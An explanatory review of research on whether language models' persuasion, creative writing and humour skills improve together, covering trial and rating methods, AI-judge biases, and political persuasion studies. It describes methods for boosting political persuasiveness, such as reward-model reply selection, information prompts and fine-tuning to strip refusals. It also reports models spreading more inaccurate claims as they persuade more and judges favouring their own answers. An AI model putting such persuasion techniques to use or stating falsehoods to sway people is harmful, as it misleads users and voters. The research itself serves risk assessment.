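# Whether AI systems' skills at persuasion, creative writing and humour improve together

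## How persuasion, creative writing and humour are measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue or answer the text a user gives it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their chatbots on these models. The same model can argue for a change in the tax system, write a short story and produce a page of jokes. Researchers have measured all three abilities. The models that change the most minds may or may not also write the best fiction or the funniest jokes, and each skill may or may not improve as models become larger and more capable.

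A story or an argument succeeds or fails by its effect on a reader, so measuring that success requires people or a substitute for them. Persuasion researchers borrowed their method from political science and medicine, and they report attitude change in percentage points. Researchers who study fiction and jokes mostly use contests between models and report a score similar to a chess rating. These two measures cannot be compared directly.

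### The randomised persuasion trial

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a typical design in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Each participant first rates a policy proposal on three questions, each with a scale from 0 to 100, and the average rating measures their attitude. Software then randomly assigns the participant either to a partner who argues for the proposal or to a control group. The participant and partner exchange two to ten rounds of text messages, and the participant answers the same three questions again. The persuasive effect is the average difference in final attitude between the persuasion group and the control group.

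Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. Trials include a control group because attitudes drift without persuasion, as when people have second thoughts, read a question differently the second time, or guess what the researchers hope to see. Trials differ in what the control group does. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the control group had no persuasive conversation. In the 2026 trials, it chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, which was travel in *DeliberationBench* (2026). Half of the topics in *DeliberationBench* concerned chatbots, so merely talking to one might have changed people's views.

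Here is an invented trial with eight people, far too few for real use.

| Group | Attitudes before | Attitudes after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks to the AI persuader | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 31, 49, 68, 88 | 50 | 59 |
| Control | 22, 44, 60, 82 | 24, 47, 61, 84 | 52 | 54 |

The persuaded group's final average is 5 points higher than the control group's, but the control group happened to start 2 points higher. The persuaded group rose by 9 points and the control group by 2, which suggests an effect nearer 7. Researchers usually correct for such starting differences with a regression, a formula that predicts each person's final attitude from their starting attitude and their group. Here it estimates the effect at 6.9 points.

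Correcting for people's earlier answers matters more than the small difference suggests, because people in the example disagree with each other by as much as 60 points, while the conversation moves each of them by about 10. Without the earlier answers, the effect would be hard to distinguish from that disagreement. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* found that repeated measurement adds a good deal of precision and little or no bias, even though asking twice could make people cling to their first answer.

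An effect of 7 percentage points could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that 7% of people changed their minds. If some people quit before the final questions because the persuader irritates them, the treatment and control groups are no longer alike. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues reran their analysis with each missing final answer replaced by the same person's earlier one, which assumes that the conversation did not change the views of people who left. No adjustment deals with the setting, in which volunteers are paid to spend some minutes on a political conversation that they might never have begun on their own.

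### What counts as creative, and what counts as funny

Psychologists have no agreed definition of creativity. The most common one asks for two things at once, novelty and quality: a creative piece is unusual, and it is also good or fitting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, put this as a product:

creativity = novelty × quality

with both quantities between 0 and 1. A page of random letters may score 1 for novelty, but its quality is 0 and so is the product. A famous sonnet copied out word for word fails the other way round. An average would give each of them a respectable 0.5, which is the reason to multiply. A rather odd story with novelty 0.5 and quality 0.8 gets 0.4, and beats a polished, familiar one with 0.2 and 0.9, which gets 0.18.

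Researchers measure novelty by comparing a text with other texts. Wang and colleagues calculate the share of four-word sequences in a text that never occur in the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Other researchers measure output diversity by comparing a model's answers to the same request with one another. The two methods have led to opposite conclusions about whether larger models are more creative. Quality is even harder to measure, and researchers usually rely on ratings from readers, experts or another model.

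Humour involves two skills that are easy to confuse. Humour judgement is the ability to predict which of several jokes people will find funniest, or to explain why a joke works. Humour production is the ability to write new jokes that people find funny. A test of judgement can have an answer key. For example, if a thousand readers have already voted on two captions for a cartoon, a model can be scored on whether it picks the winner, and guessing gets half of such pairs right. A test of production has no answer key, so people have to read the new jokes and judge them. A person can judge jokes well without being able to write funny ones, and there is no obvious reason why the same could not be true of a model.

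### Blind comparison and ratings

Marks out of ten for a story are hard to compare, because one reader's 7 is another reader's 5. Many researchers therefore show a reader two texts and ask only which is better, a method called pairwise comparison. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where a visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation cannot influence the choice.

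To turn thousands of such votes into a ranking, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every contestant a single strength and makes the chance of a win depend only on the gap between two strengths. On the scale that chess players know as Elo, where A and B are the two ratings, the formula is

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Suppose one model has a rating of 1,100 for its short stories and another has 1,000. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The higher-rated model's chance of being preferred is 1/1.56, or 64%. Readers would still prefer the other model's story about one time in three, even though 100 points can be a clear lead on a leaderboard. The higher-rated model's chance rises to 76% with a gap of 200 points and 91% with a gap of 400.

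In practice, researchers start with the votes, and a computer searches for the ratings that make those votes most probable. The original Elo method instead changes the ratings after every contest. In the version that Ajayi and Mitra (2026) use in *HumorRank*, a tournament for jokes, a model rated 1,100 would lose about 20 points if it lost to one rated 1,000, because the update multiplies its expected chance of winning (0.64) by 32. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the matches. That makes more sense for a chess player, whose strength changes over a career, than for a model that stays the same from one vote to the next. Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry, which uses all the votes at once. *HumorRank* also ranks models by Bradley-Terry, with Elo ratings averaged over ten random match orders as a cross-check.

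*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists among the method's assumptions that the match-ups are an unbiased sample and that a chain of comparisons connects every model to every other. If one group of models met only its own members, the votes could not show how that group compares with the rest. A single strength per model also cannot represent circular preferences, in which readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The ratings are relative, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change the predictions. The top model in a joke tournament may therefore be quite unfunny, and finding out requires entering jokes by people in the same contest.

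### AI judges

Comparing every pair of models takes many readers. Nine models make 36 pairs, so 300 prompts require 10,800 comparisons, even if each is read only once. Researchers often use another language model, called an AI judge, instead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) noted that this method works at large scale and that the judge can explain each verdict in writing. It also described three weaknesses, which later researchers have studied in more detail: AI judges may favour longer texts, texts in a certain position, or texts they wrote themselves.

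*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the length and position of summaries affect AI judges' choices. Four models summarised 200 newspaper articles about science, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. When the judges picked a winner, they chose the longer summary 74% of the time, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The figure fell to 57% after the researchers had the models rewrite every summary to about a tenth of the article's length. Some of the original preference could be fair, since a longer summary may contain more information. A preference for length would probably be a bigger problem in judging jokes, which often need to be short. A standard correction may not fix it, since *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between model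 families.

To test for position bias, Zarei and colleagues showed judges each pair of summaries twice, with the order reversed. When the judges had to choose a winner, they contradicted themselves by picking the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Random choice would do so in 50%. The summaries in each pair were very similar, and position probably decides the verdict when there is little else to separate them. Allowing a verdict of "equal" and making the judge assess each criterion before choosing cut the disagreement between the two verdicts by 44% to 65%. A consistent judge may still disagree with human readers.

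Self-preference is harder to establish, because a strong model that picks its own answers may simply be right. Even when its own answer is worse, the question may have been too hard for it, leaving it close to guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated self-preference from guessing by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. Only the extra votes for the judge's own answer counted as self-preference. On one set of open-ended tasks, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers 37.6% of its vote, but only 4.9 percentage points remained after subtracting the vote it gave the other model's answers. For Gemma 2 9B, another small model, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained. Some judges therefore do favour their own answers, but by much less than the raw figures suggest. Zarei and colleagues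 found no overall self-preference in the one judge that had also written summaries.

A judge may also favour the style of AI text in general. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) gave 100 stories by people and 100 by AI systems to human readers and an AI judge, without saying who wrote which. On a five-point scale for creativity, the readers gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that chance could easily explain. The judge gave every AI story the full 5. Identical scores cannot rank the models that wrote the stories, so the problem matters even in a study that compares only AI systems. Jokes add a further difficulty, because a model that is poor at judging humour may end up grading how well other models write it. Ajayi and Mitra tested several judges before their tournament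 and dropped those that favoured models from their own family or gave nearly everything the same score.

### Correlation and partial correlation

When the same models have scores on two skills, a correlation summarises how closely the scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 the scores lie exactly on a rising line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 they lie exactly on a falling line.

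A high correlation between writing and humour need not mean that the two have anything special in common. Both may follow general capability, a model's overall level on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Researchers summarise general capability by one broad test, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, or by an index that merges many tests. Take eight invented models, four weak and four strong:

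| General capability | Writing and humour scores of the four models |
|---|---|
| Weak | 30 and 30; 30 and 50; 50 and 30; 50 and 50 |
| Strong | 70 and 70; 70 and 90; 90 and 70; 90 and 90 |

Across all eight models, writing and humour correlate at 0.8, entirely because the strong models are better at both than the weak ones. Within each group, the models that write better are no funnier than the others.

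Partial correlation does this comparison with a formula. Write WH for the correlation between writing and humour, and WC and HC for the correlation of each with general capability. Then

partial correlation = (WH − WC × HC) / √((1 − WC²) × (1 − HC²))

In the example, WC and HC are both about 0.894, so their product is 0.8 and the numerator is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. If writing and humour had correlated at 0.9, the result would have been 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, leaving part of their correlation unexplained.

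A correlation that remains after subtracting general capability may still not show a specific link between the two skills. An index of general capability is imperfect, so subtracting it leaves some of that capability's effect in the scores. If one AI judge scored both skills and gives higher scores to long, polished answers, models that write such answers will do well on both. Random noise in the scores can also hide a relation by pulling the correlation towards zero. A narrow choice of models can hide one too, and someone who tested only the four strong models would have found no correlation. To study many skills at once, researchers use factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind a whole table of scores.

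### Three questions about scaling

The phrase "these skills scale together" can mean at least three things: that each skill rises with model size, that each rises with general capability, or that the skills rise with one another.

Size means the number of parameters in a model (its adjustable numbers) or the amount of computation used to train it. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Llama3-405B, for instance, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which comes to roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Because these figures span such a wide range, the researchers use their logarithm and measure how much persuasion changes with each tenfold increase in compute.

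General capability depends on a model's size, on the quality of its training text, and on post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model responds. So a recent small model can beat an old large one on most tests. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same post-training. They could not do this with the commercial models, whose developers use their own undisclosed methods.

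A hypothetical set of four models shows how far apart the three answers can be.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | General capability | Persuasive effect (points) | Writing rating | Humour rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 10 | 80 | 9 | 1,200 | 1,150 |
| C | 100 | 40 | 5 | 1,200 | 1,150 |
| D | 100 | 80 | 9 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Among these models, persuasion rises with general capability but is unrelated to size. Writing and humour are unrelated to capability, size or persuasion, but they correlate perfectly with each other, perhaps because the developers of B and C trained those models further on fiction and comedy. Bigger models would seem to write worse if we compared only B and D, and better if we compared only A and C.

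In real collections of models, size and capability usually rise together, and only an unusual mix of models can separate them. Testing whether the skills improve together also requires results from the same models on both kinds of test. A persuasion trial needs hundreds of participants for each model, whereas an AI judge can score another model's jokes in an afternoon.

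## Political persuasion and model size: experiments with 24 and 19 models

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, led two studies that each compared many models on the same persuasion task. The first, published in March 2025, used short written messages, and the second, published in December 2025, used conversations. Both found that larger models are more persuasive. The first study attributed most of that advantage to a very basic skill, and the second found that how a company trains and instructs a model can affect its persuasiveness more than another tenfold increase in size.

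### Written messages from 24 models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words, three per model on each of ten US political issues. The messages argued for positions such as abolishing the electoral college and adding restrictions at the border. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, had 70 million parameters. The largest were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the most capable models of early 2024, whose sizes Anthropic and OpenAI keep secret. The other 22 were open models, which anyone can download and retrain. The researchers gave these 22 the same post-training, on 10,000 general examples of instructions with good answers.

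A total of 25,982 American adults took part in April and May 2024. Of these, 75% read a message from a model, 5% read one that people had written, and 20% were a control group and read nothing. Participants gave their opinions only once, after any reading, so the researchers could not correct for starting attitudes. They corrected for party, ideology and political knowledge instead, which is less precise.

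Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, an earlier draft of the same study, fitted this relation between size and effect:

persuasive effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × (ln N − average of ln N)

N is the number of parameters, and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by 0.69 whenever N doubles. A model of average size moved attitudes by 5.77 percentage points. Each doubling in size added about 0.9 points (1.26 × 0.69), and each tenfold increase added 2.9.

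The returns diminish because each doubling takes more parameters than the one before. Going from 7 billion parameters to 14 billion adds 0.9 points, while adding the same 7 billion to a model with 70 billion adds only 0.12.

The two commercial models were less persuasive than the formula predicted. If each had 300 billion parameters, as the researchers assumed, it should have beaten a 7-billion-parameter model by 4.7 points, but neither was significantly more persuasive than one such model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. The true curve may flatten faster than a logarithm. But the estimate for each model is rough because it rests on only 30 messages, and more flexible curves did not fit the data significantly better. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, which an earlier experiment had shown to be effective.

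Model size also helped more on some issues than on others. Messages against affirmative action moved attitudes little, and larger models did not do much better. Messages on privatising veterans' healthcare had bigger effects, which increased more with model size.

### Coherence and staying on topic

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what the larger models did better. They measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and share of moral and emotional words, but none of these reliably predicted how persuasive a model was. A much cruder measure, which they called task completion, did predict it. A message gets one point each for being in readable English, being about the assigned issue, and arguing for the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored a sample of 200 messages by hand. GPT-4, which agreed with the human scores 96% of the time, then scored the whole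 set.

Models that averaged 2 points or less had no estimated persuasive effect, and the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3 points. Larger models also scored higher. When the researchers adjusted for the task score, the relation between size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

A larger model can be more persuasive on average just because it writes usable messages more often. Suppose that any usable message moves readers by 8 points and an unusable one does nothing. A small model that writes a usable message six times in ten will average 4.8 points, and a large model that always does so will average 8, even though its arguments are no better. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had perfect task scores, so making them larger could not have made them more persuasive in this way.

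This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers did not register the analysis in advance, and they could not randomly assign task completion to models. Size and task completion rise together, so it is hard for any regression to separate them. The task score also can't show whether larger models argue better as well as more reliably, because an adequate message and a brilliant one both get 3. The published version is more cautious than the draft and calls task completion a "potential mediator" of the larger models' advantage.

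### Conversation against a single message

A 200-word message may also be too short to show what a strong model can do. In conversation, the model can answer objections and raise points the other person seems not to know. For the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 models and 707 political positions. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people joined more than one, so there were 42,357 different people. Participants had to stay for only two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

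For both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a conversation had an immediate effect about 50% larger than a written message from the same model. A message from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation's effect was 2.9 points larger. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message had an effect of 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6.

Conversation's advantage over a written message may not last. When the researchers asked participants for their attitudes again a month after the first experiment, the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, or 36% of its original size. The effect of the written message fell less, from 6.1 points to 3.0, almost level with conversation. The margins of error are about 1 point for the conversation and 1.5 for the message, so some difference could remain. In a second round of conversations on a wider range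 of issues, 42% of the effect remained.

An effect of 3 points after a single short exposure is still notable. But the follow-up covered only GPT-4o, and the study compared models, prompts and training methods using only attitudes measured straight after the conversation, so it is unclear whether the more persuasive models also have more lasting effects.

### Does scale matter little?

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models that had no special training in persuasion, measuring scale by training compute. Across all 17, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The increase was 1.83 points among the ten open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, and 0.32 points among the seven that kept their developers' post-training. The 95% interval for those seven (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) was −1.18 to 1.85.

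These are some of the results from the first experiment. Llama is a family of open models from Meta.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (10^21 operations) | Post-training by | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 7 | Researchers | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 | 168 | Researchers | 5.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 8 | 720 | Researchers | 5.2 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 | 768 | Researchers | 7.4 |
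| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 | 1,296 | Researchers | 6.3 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | 72 | 1,296 | Alibaba | 8.7 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 70 | 6,300 | Researchers | 8.0 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 405 | 36,450 | Researchers | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Undisclosed | About 38,100 | OpenAI | 8.4 |

The researchers concluded that near-future gains in persuasion will probably come more from post-training and prompting than from scale. But scale also mattered, as the table shows. Between the smallest and largest models with the same post-training, compute rose about 5,000-fold and the persuasive effect rose by 7.5 points, a larger difference than any prompt or training method in the study made.

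Extending the fitted line beyond the largest models of 2025, the researchers predicted that ten times more compute would add 1.6 points to a current effect of 10.6, and that a hundred times more would add 3.2. Even these predictions may be too high. Among the Llama models, the ninefold increase in compute from 8 to 70 billion parameters came with 2.7 more points, but the next sixfold increase came with only 0.75. These differences are noisy, but they resemble the pattern in the message study, where increasing model size helped most among small models.

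The strongest evidence that post-training matters comes from comparing versions of the same model. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for its August 2024 version. As far as outsiders know, the two are the same size and differ only in post-training. Qwen1.5-72B provides a cleaner comparison because its size is public. Its effect was 6.3 points with the researchers' post-training and 8.7 with Alibaba's. Conversely, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had equal effects in the second experiment, although GPT-4o has far higher general capability and probably took about 15 times as much compute to train.

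Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap of 3.5 points between the two versions of GPT-4o, more than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. That figure includes conversations in which a second model helped to choose the replies. The gap between the two versions as OpenAI released them was 3.15 points, about the same as the gain predicted from the hundredfold increase. In both comparisons, the gap between the versions was measured, but the gain from compute was extrapolated.

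The nearly flat line among the seven developer-trained models is weaker evidence. Their companies mostly do not publish training compute, so the researchers relied on outside estimates. They put GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 operations in the main analysis and at four times that in a supplementary table. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is based on remarks by industry insiders. With only seven models and such uncertain compute estimates, the analysis could easily miss a real effect of scale. A direct test did find, though only barely, that scale had a smaller effect among these models than among the ten open ones.

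Training compute is also an incomplete measure of scale. Llama3.1-8B and Qwen1.5-32B were trained with nearly the same amount, yet the Qwen model, with four times as many parameters, was 2.1 points more persuasive. Qwen1.5-7B was as persuasive as Llama3.1-8B with less than a quarter of the compute. The measure does not reflect the quality of the training text or the computation used in post-training. It also excludes the reasoning that many newer models do before they answer, so the results are a poor guide to how persuasive the largest models of late 2026 are.

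### A reward model that picks the replies

Developers do not normally train their models to change political attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods of such training in their second experiment to see what it could add to the models' persuasiveness.

The first method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples. The researchers used 9,270 conversations that had moved people further than their starting attitudes and backgrounds would predict. This added 0.26 points on average to the two Llama models they trained, a gain that could be due to chance.

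The second method was a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. To make it, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations. They cut each conversation off at different points and trained the model to predict how persuaded the person would be at the end. They also trained it to predict the person's next reply and their ratings of the conversation, which helped stop it from just memorising the examples.

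At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. A reply with a predicted final attitude of 66, for example, would be chosen over replies with predictions of 58 and 61. This selection did not change the persuading model itself.

This selection added an average of 2.3 points to the Llama models' starting effect of 7.3. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gained most, going from 5.93 points to 8.97. That made it about as persuasive as a much larger model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had an effect of 8.55 in the same experiment.

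Hackenburg and colleagues take this to mean that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems, but their experiment does not quite show that. The small Llama wrote candidate replies, but a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose among them at every turn, so the whole system was not small. It also depended on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A small reward model might work nearly as well, but the researchers did not test one.

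The method did much less for models their developers had already post-trained. It made no measurable difference to them in the second experiment and added 0.8 points in the third. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which would leave little to gain from choosing the best of 12 candidates.

### Relative and absolute gains

The study's headline figure for post-training, an increase of "as much as 51%", refers to the small Llama. It rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points, an absolute gain of 3.04 points and a relative gain of 51%.

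The 51% is the largest relative gain among the models tested, and it comes from one of the weakest. A relative gain looks larger when the starting point is low. The same 3.04 points would have been a gain of 26% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which started at 11.76. The reward model actually raised that version by 0.98 points, or 8%, and the large Llama, with 405 billion parameters, by 2.12 points, or 28%.

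### Training in successive stages

A smaller experiment from October 2026 reached a different result about which kind of training works. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they fine-tuned it on web pages about conspiracy theories, which removed the remaining refusals. They then fine-tuned it on arguments from a persuasion dataset published by Anthropic. Finally, they used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that had changed more minds.

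The 835 American participants each read texts on ten issues. Some read neutral texts, and the others read texts from GPT-4 or from the Llama model after one, two or all three stages. The second stage raised the average attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, a standardised difference of 0.30, or three-tenths of the typical spread between participants. The third stage raised the average to 0.185, a difference that chance could easily explain.

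Supervised fine-tuning thus helped here but had no clear benefit in the conversation study, perhaps because the models had different starting points. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models trained on 100,000 ordinary conversations, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues began with one that had just been trained on conspiracy websites and so had more room to improve. Dalmiere and colleagues did not test the Llama without the conspiracy training, so the experiment cannot show whether their persuasion training would improve an ordinary model. Preference training may have failed because its pairs came from the same dataset as the previous stage. It also changes the model itself, whereas the reward model in the conversation study selected each reply using a particular person's earlier answers.

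Oddly, GPT-4's texts changed attitudes by 0.055, no more than the neutral texts did, although it had instructions to persuade and details about each reader. In the message study, GPT-4 Turbo was among the most persuasive models. This contrast casts some doubt on how well the new experiment, which was not preregistered, measured persuasion. The experiment also used one small model, so it cannot show how model size affects persuasion.

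### Prompts and personal details

Changing a model's instructions takes far less work than retraining it. In the conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. In the basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and in the others they described particular strategies.

The best prompt told the model to lead with facts and evidence, especially ones the person was unlikely to know. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Letting the model mix strategies added 1.4 points to the basic prompt's effect, and asking for debate-style argument added 1.3. Appeals to what other people think made no difference on average. Two strategies that psychologists and campaigners have favoured did worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, had an effect 0.8 points smaller,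 and deep canvassing, which begins with a long stretch of listening, had one 1.5 points smaller. A later experiment with four companies' chatbots, described in the next section, found a conflicting result for information-based prompts.

Storytelling, the strategy closest to creative writing, added nothing (−0.02 points). This is some evidence against the idea that skill at fiction makes a model more persuasive, but it is limited because the prompt asked only for a short emotional anecdote about someone the model had supposedly talked to online. The models may also have told such stories badly, and a person describing a real experience might do better.

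Personal details made the models only slightly more persuasive. In some conversations, the model was given the participant's starting attitude and the reasons for it. In others, the fine-tuning or the reward model also used details such as age, education and party. Averaged over all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, or about 5%, and no method added more than 1 point. The details came from a short questionnaire, so the result may not hold for a system that has months of someone's messages.

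### Factual claims and accuracy

Because the information prompt had succeeded, the researchers used GPT-4o to count checkable factual claims, and it found 466,769 in more than 91,000 conversations. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the study's conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' post-training.

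A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. The figures below show how the information prompt changed the four models' results in the third experiment. The first figure in each pair is for the other seven prompts, and the second is for the information prompt.

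| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

With the information prompt, every model made more claims, persuaded people more and became less accurate. The table suggests a similar change between the two versions of GPT-4o. Even without the prompt, the later one made three times as many claims as the earlier one, and a smaller share of them were true.

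But the number of claims cannot fully explain the differences in persuasiveness. xAI's Grok-3 made the most claims but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. In the same experiment, the prompt about what other people think produced 12 claims per conversation and the basic prompt produced 4, yet the basic prompt was 0.9 points more persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence also changes an argument's tone and relevance.

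The falsehoods do not seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues prompted the large Llama to use made-up information, its accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt, but it became no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product, because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes probably runs out of ones it can state accurately.

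Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The share of accurate claims rose from 40% for the smallest Qwen model to 74% for the largest Llama. The gains in persuasion that reduced accuracy came with particular prompts and training methods. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, and the newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points with no clear gain in persuasion.

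Finally, the researchers estimated the effect of combining the most effective choices. They trained a statistical model to predict attitude change from the AI model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. They then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured their actual effect. To avoid selecting conversations whose large effects were due to chance, they made each prediction from data that excluded that conversation.

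These 500 conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, and so had more room to move, the effect was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. Participants therefore read roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

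## Four companies' chatbots against campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) of Yale University compared chatbots with political campaign advertisements in trials with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They concluded that chatbots now outperform standard campaign advertisements, that Anthropic's Claude models persuade best, and that recent gains in general capability have made models much more persuasive. Their data support the advantage over advertisements on the two issues they tested and part of the ranking of companies, but the conclusion about capability has much weaker support.

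### The August and November trials

Both trials took place in 2025 and covered the same two policies: raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and letting immigrants in the country illegally pay the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

The August trial had 12,988 participants and used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The chatbots argued for the tuition policy and against the wage increase, whatever the participant already thought. On tuition, some participants watched a 43-second campaign video instead of talking to a chatbot. A control group watched a video on an unrelated subject.

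The November trial had 6,157 participants and used Grok 4 again, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5. This time the chatbot argued against the view each participant had given beforehand. The researchers left out the campaign videos because they thought the August models had already beaten human persuasion, so the trial cannot show how the newer models compare with advertisements.

In both trials, the chatbot was randomly assigned either a plain prompt, which told it little more than to persuade the user, or a prompt that told it to persuade with information. The median conversation had seven turns. Participants typed 68 words, and the chatbots wrote 614 in August and 757 in November.

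Participants in the Yale trials rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and the main measure was the share who ended up on the chatbot's side. An effect of 0.203 means that this share was 20.3 percentage points higher than in the control group. A participant who moves from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" adds nothing to the effect, while one who moves from neutral to "somewhat agree" counts in full. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the average attitude instead, so a 20-point effect here is not twice as large as a 10-point effect in the previous section.

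### Campaign videos

These are the August results, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Side argued | Average of four chatbots | Campaign video |
|---|---|---|
| For the tuition policy | 20.3 (0.9) | 13.5 (1.3) |
| Against the wage increase | 13.6 (0.7) | 5.9 (0.8), from an earlier study |

The tuition result is the stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to watch the video or talk to a chatbot. Even the least persuasive model, Grok 4, had an effect of 18.8 points.

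The researchers had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They moved the participants who saw the blank page into the control group and took the video's effect from a study they had run with three colleagues in March 2025. That study, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), found an effect of 9.7 points for a 30-second advertisement.

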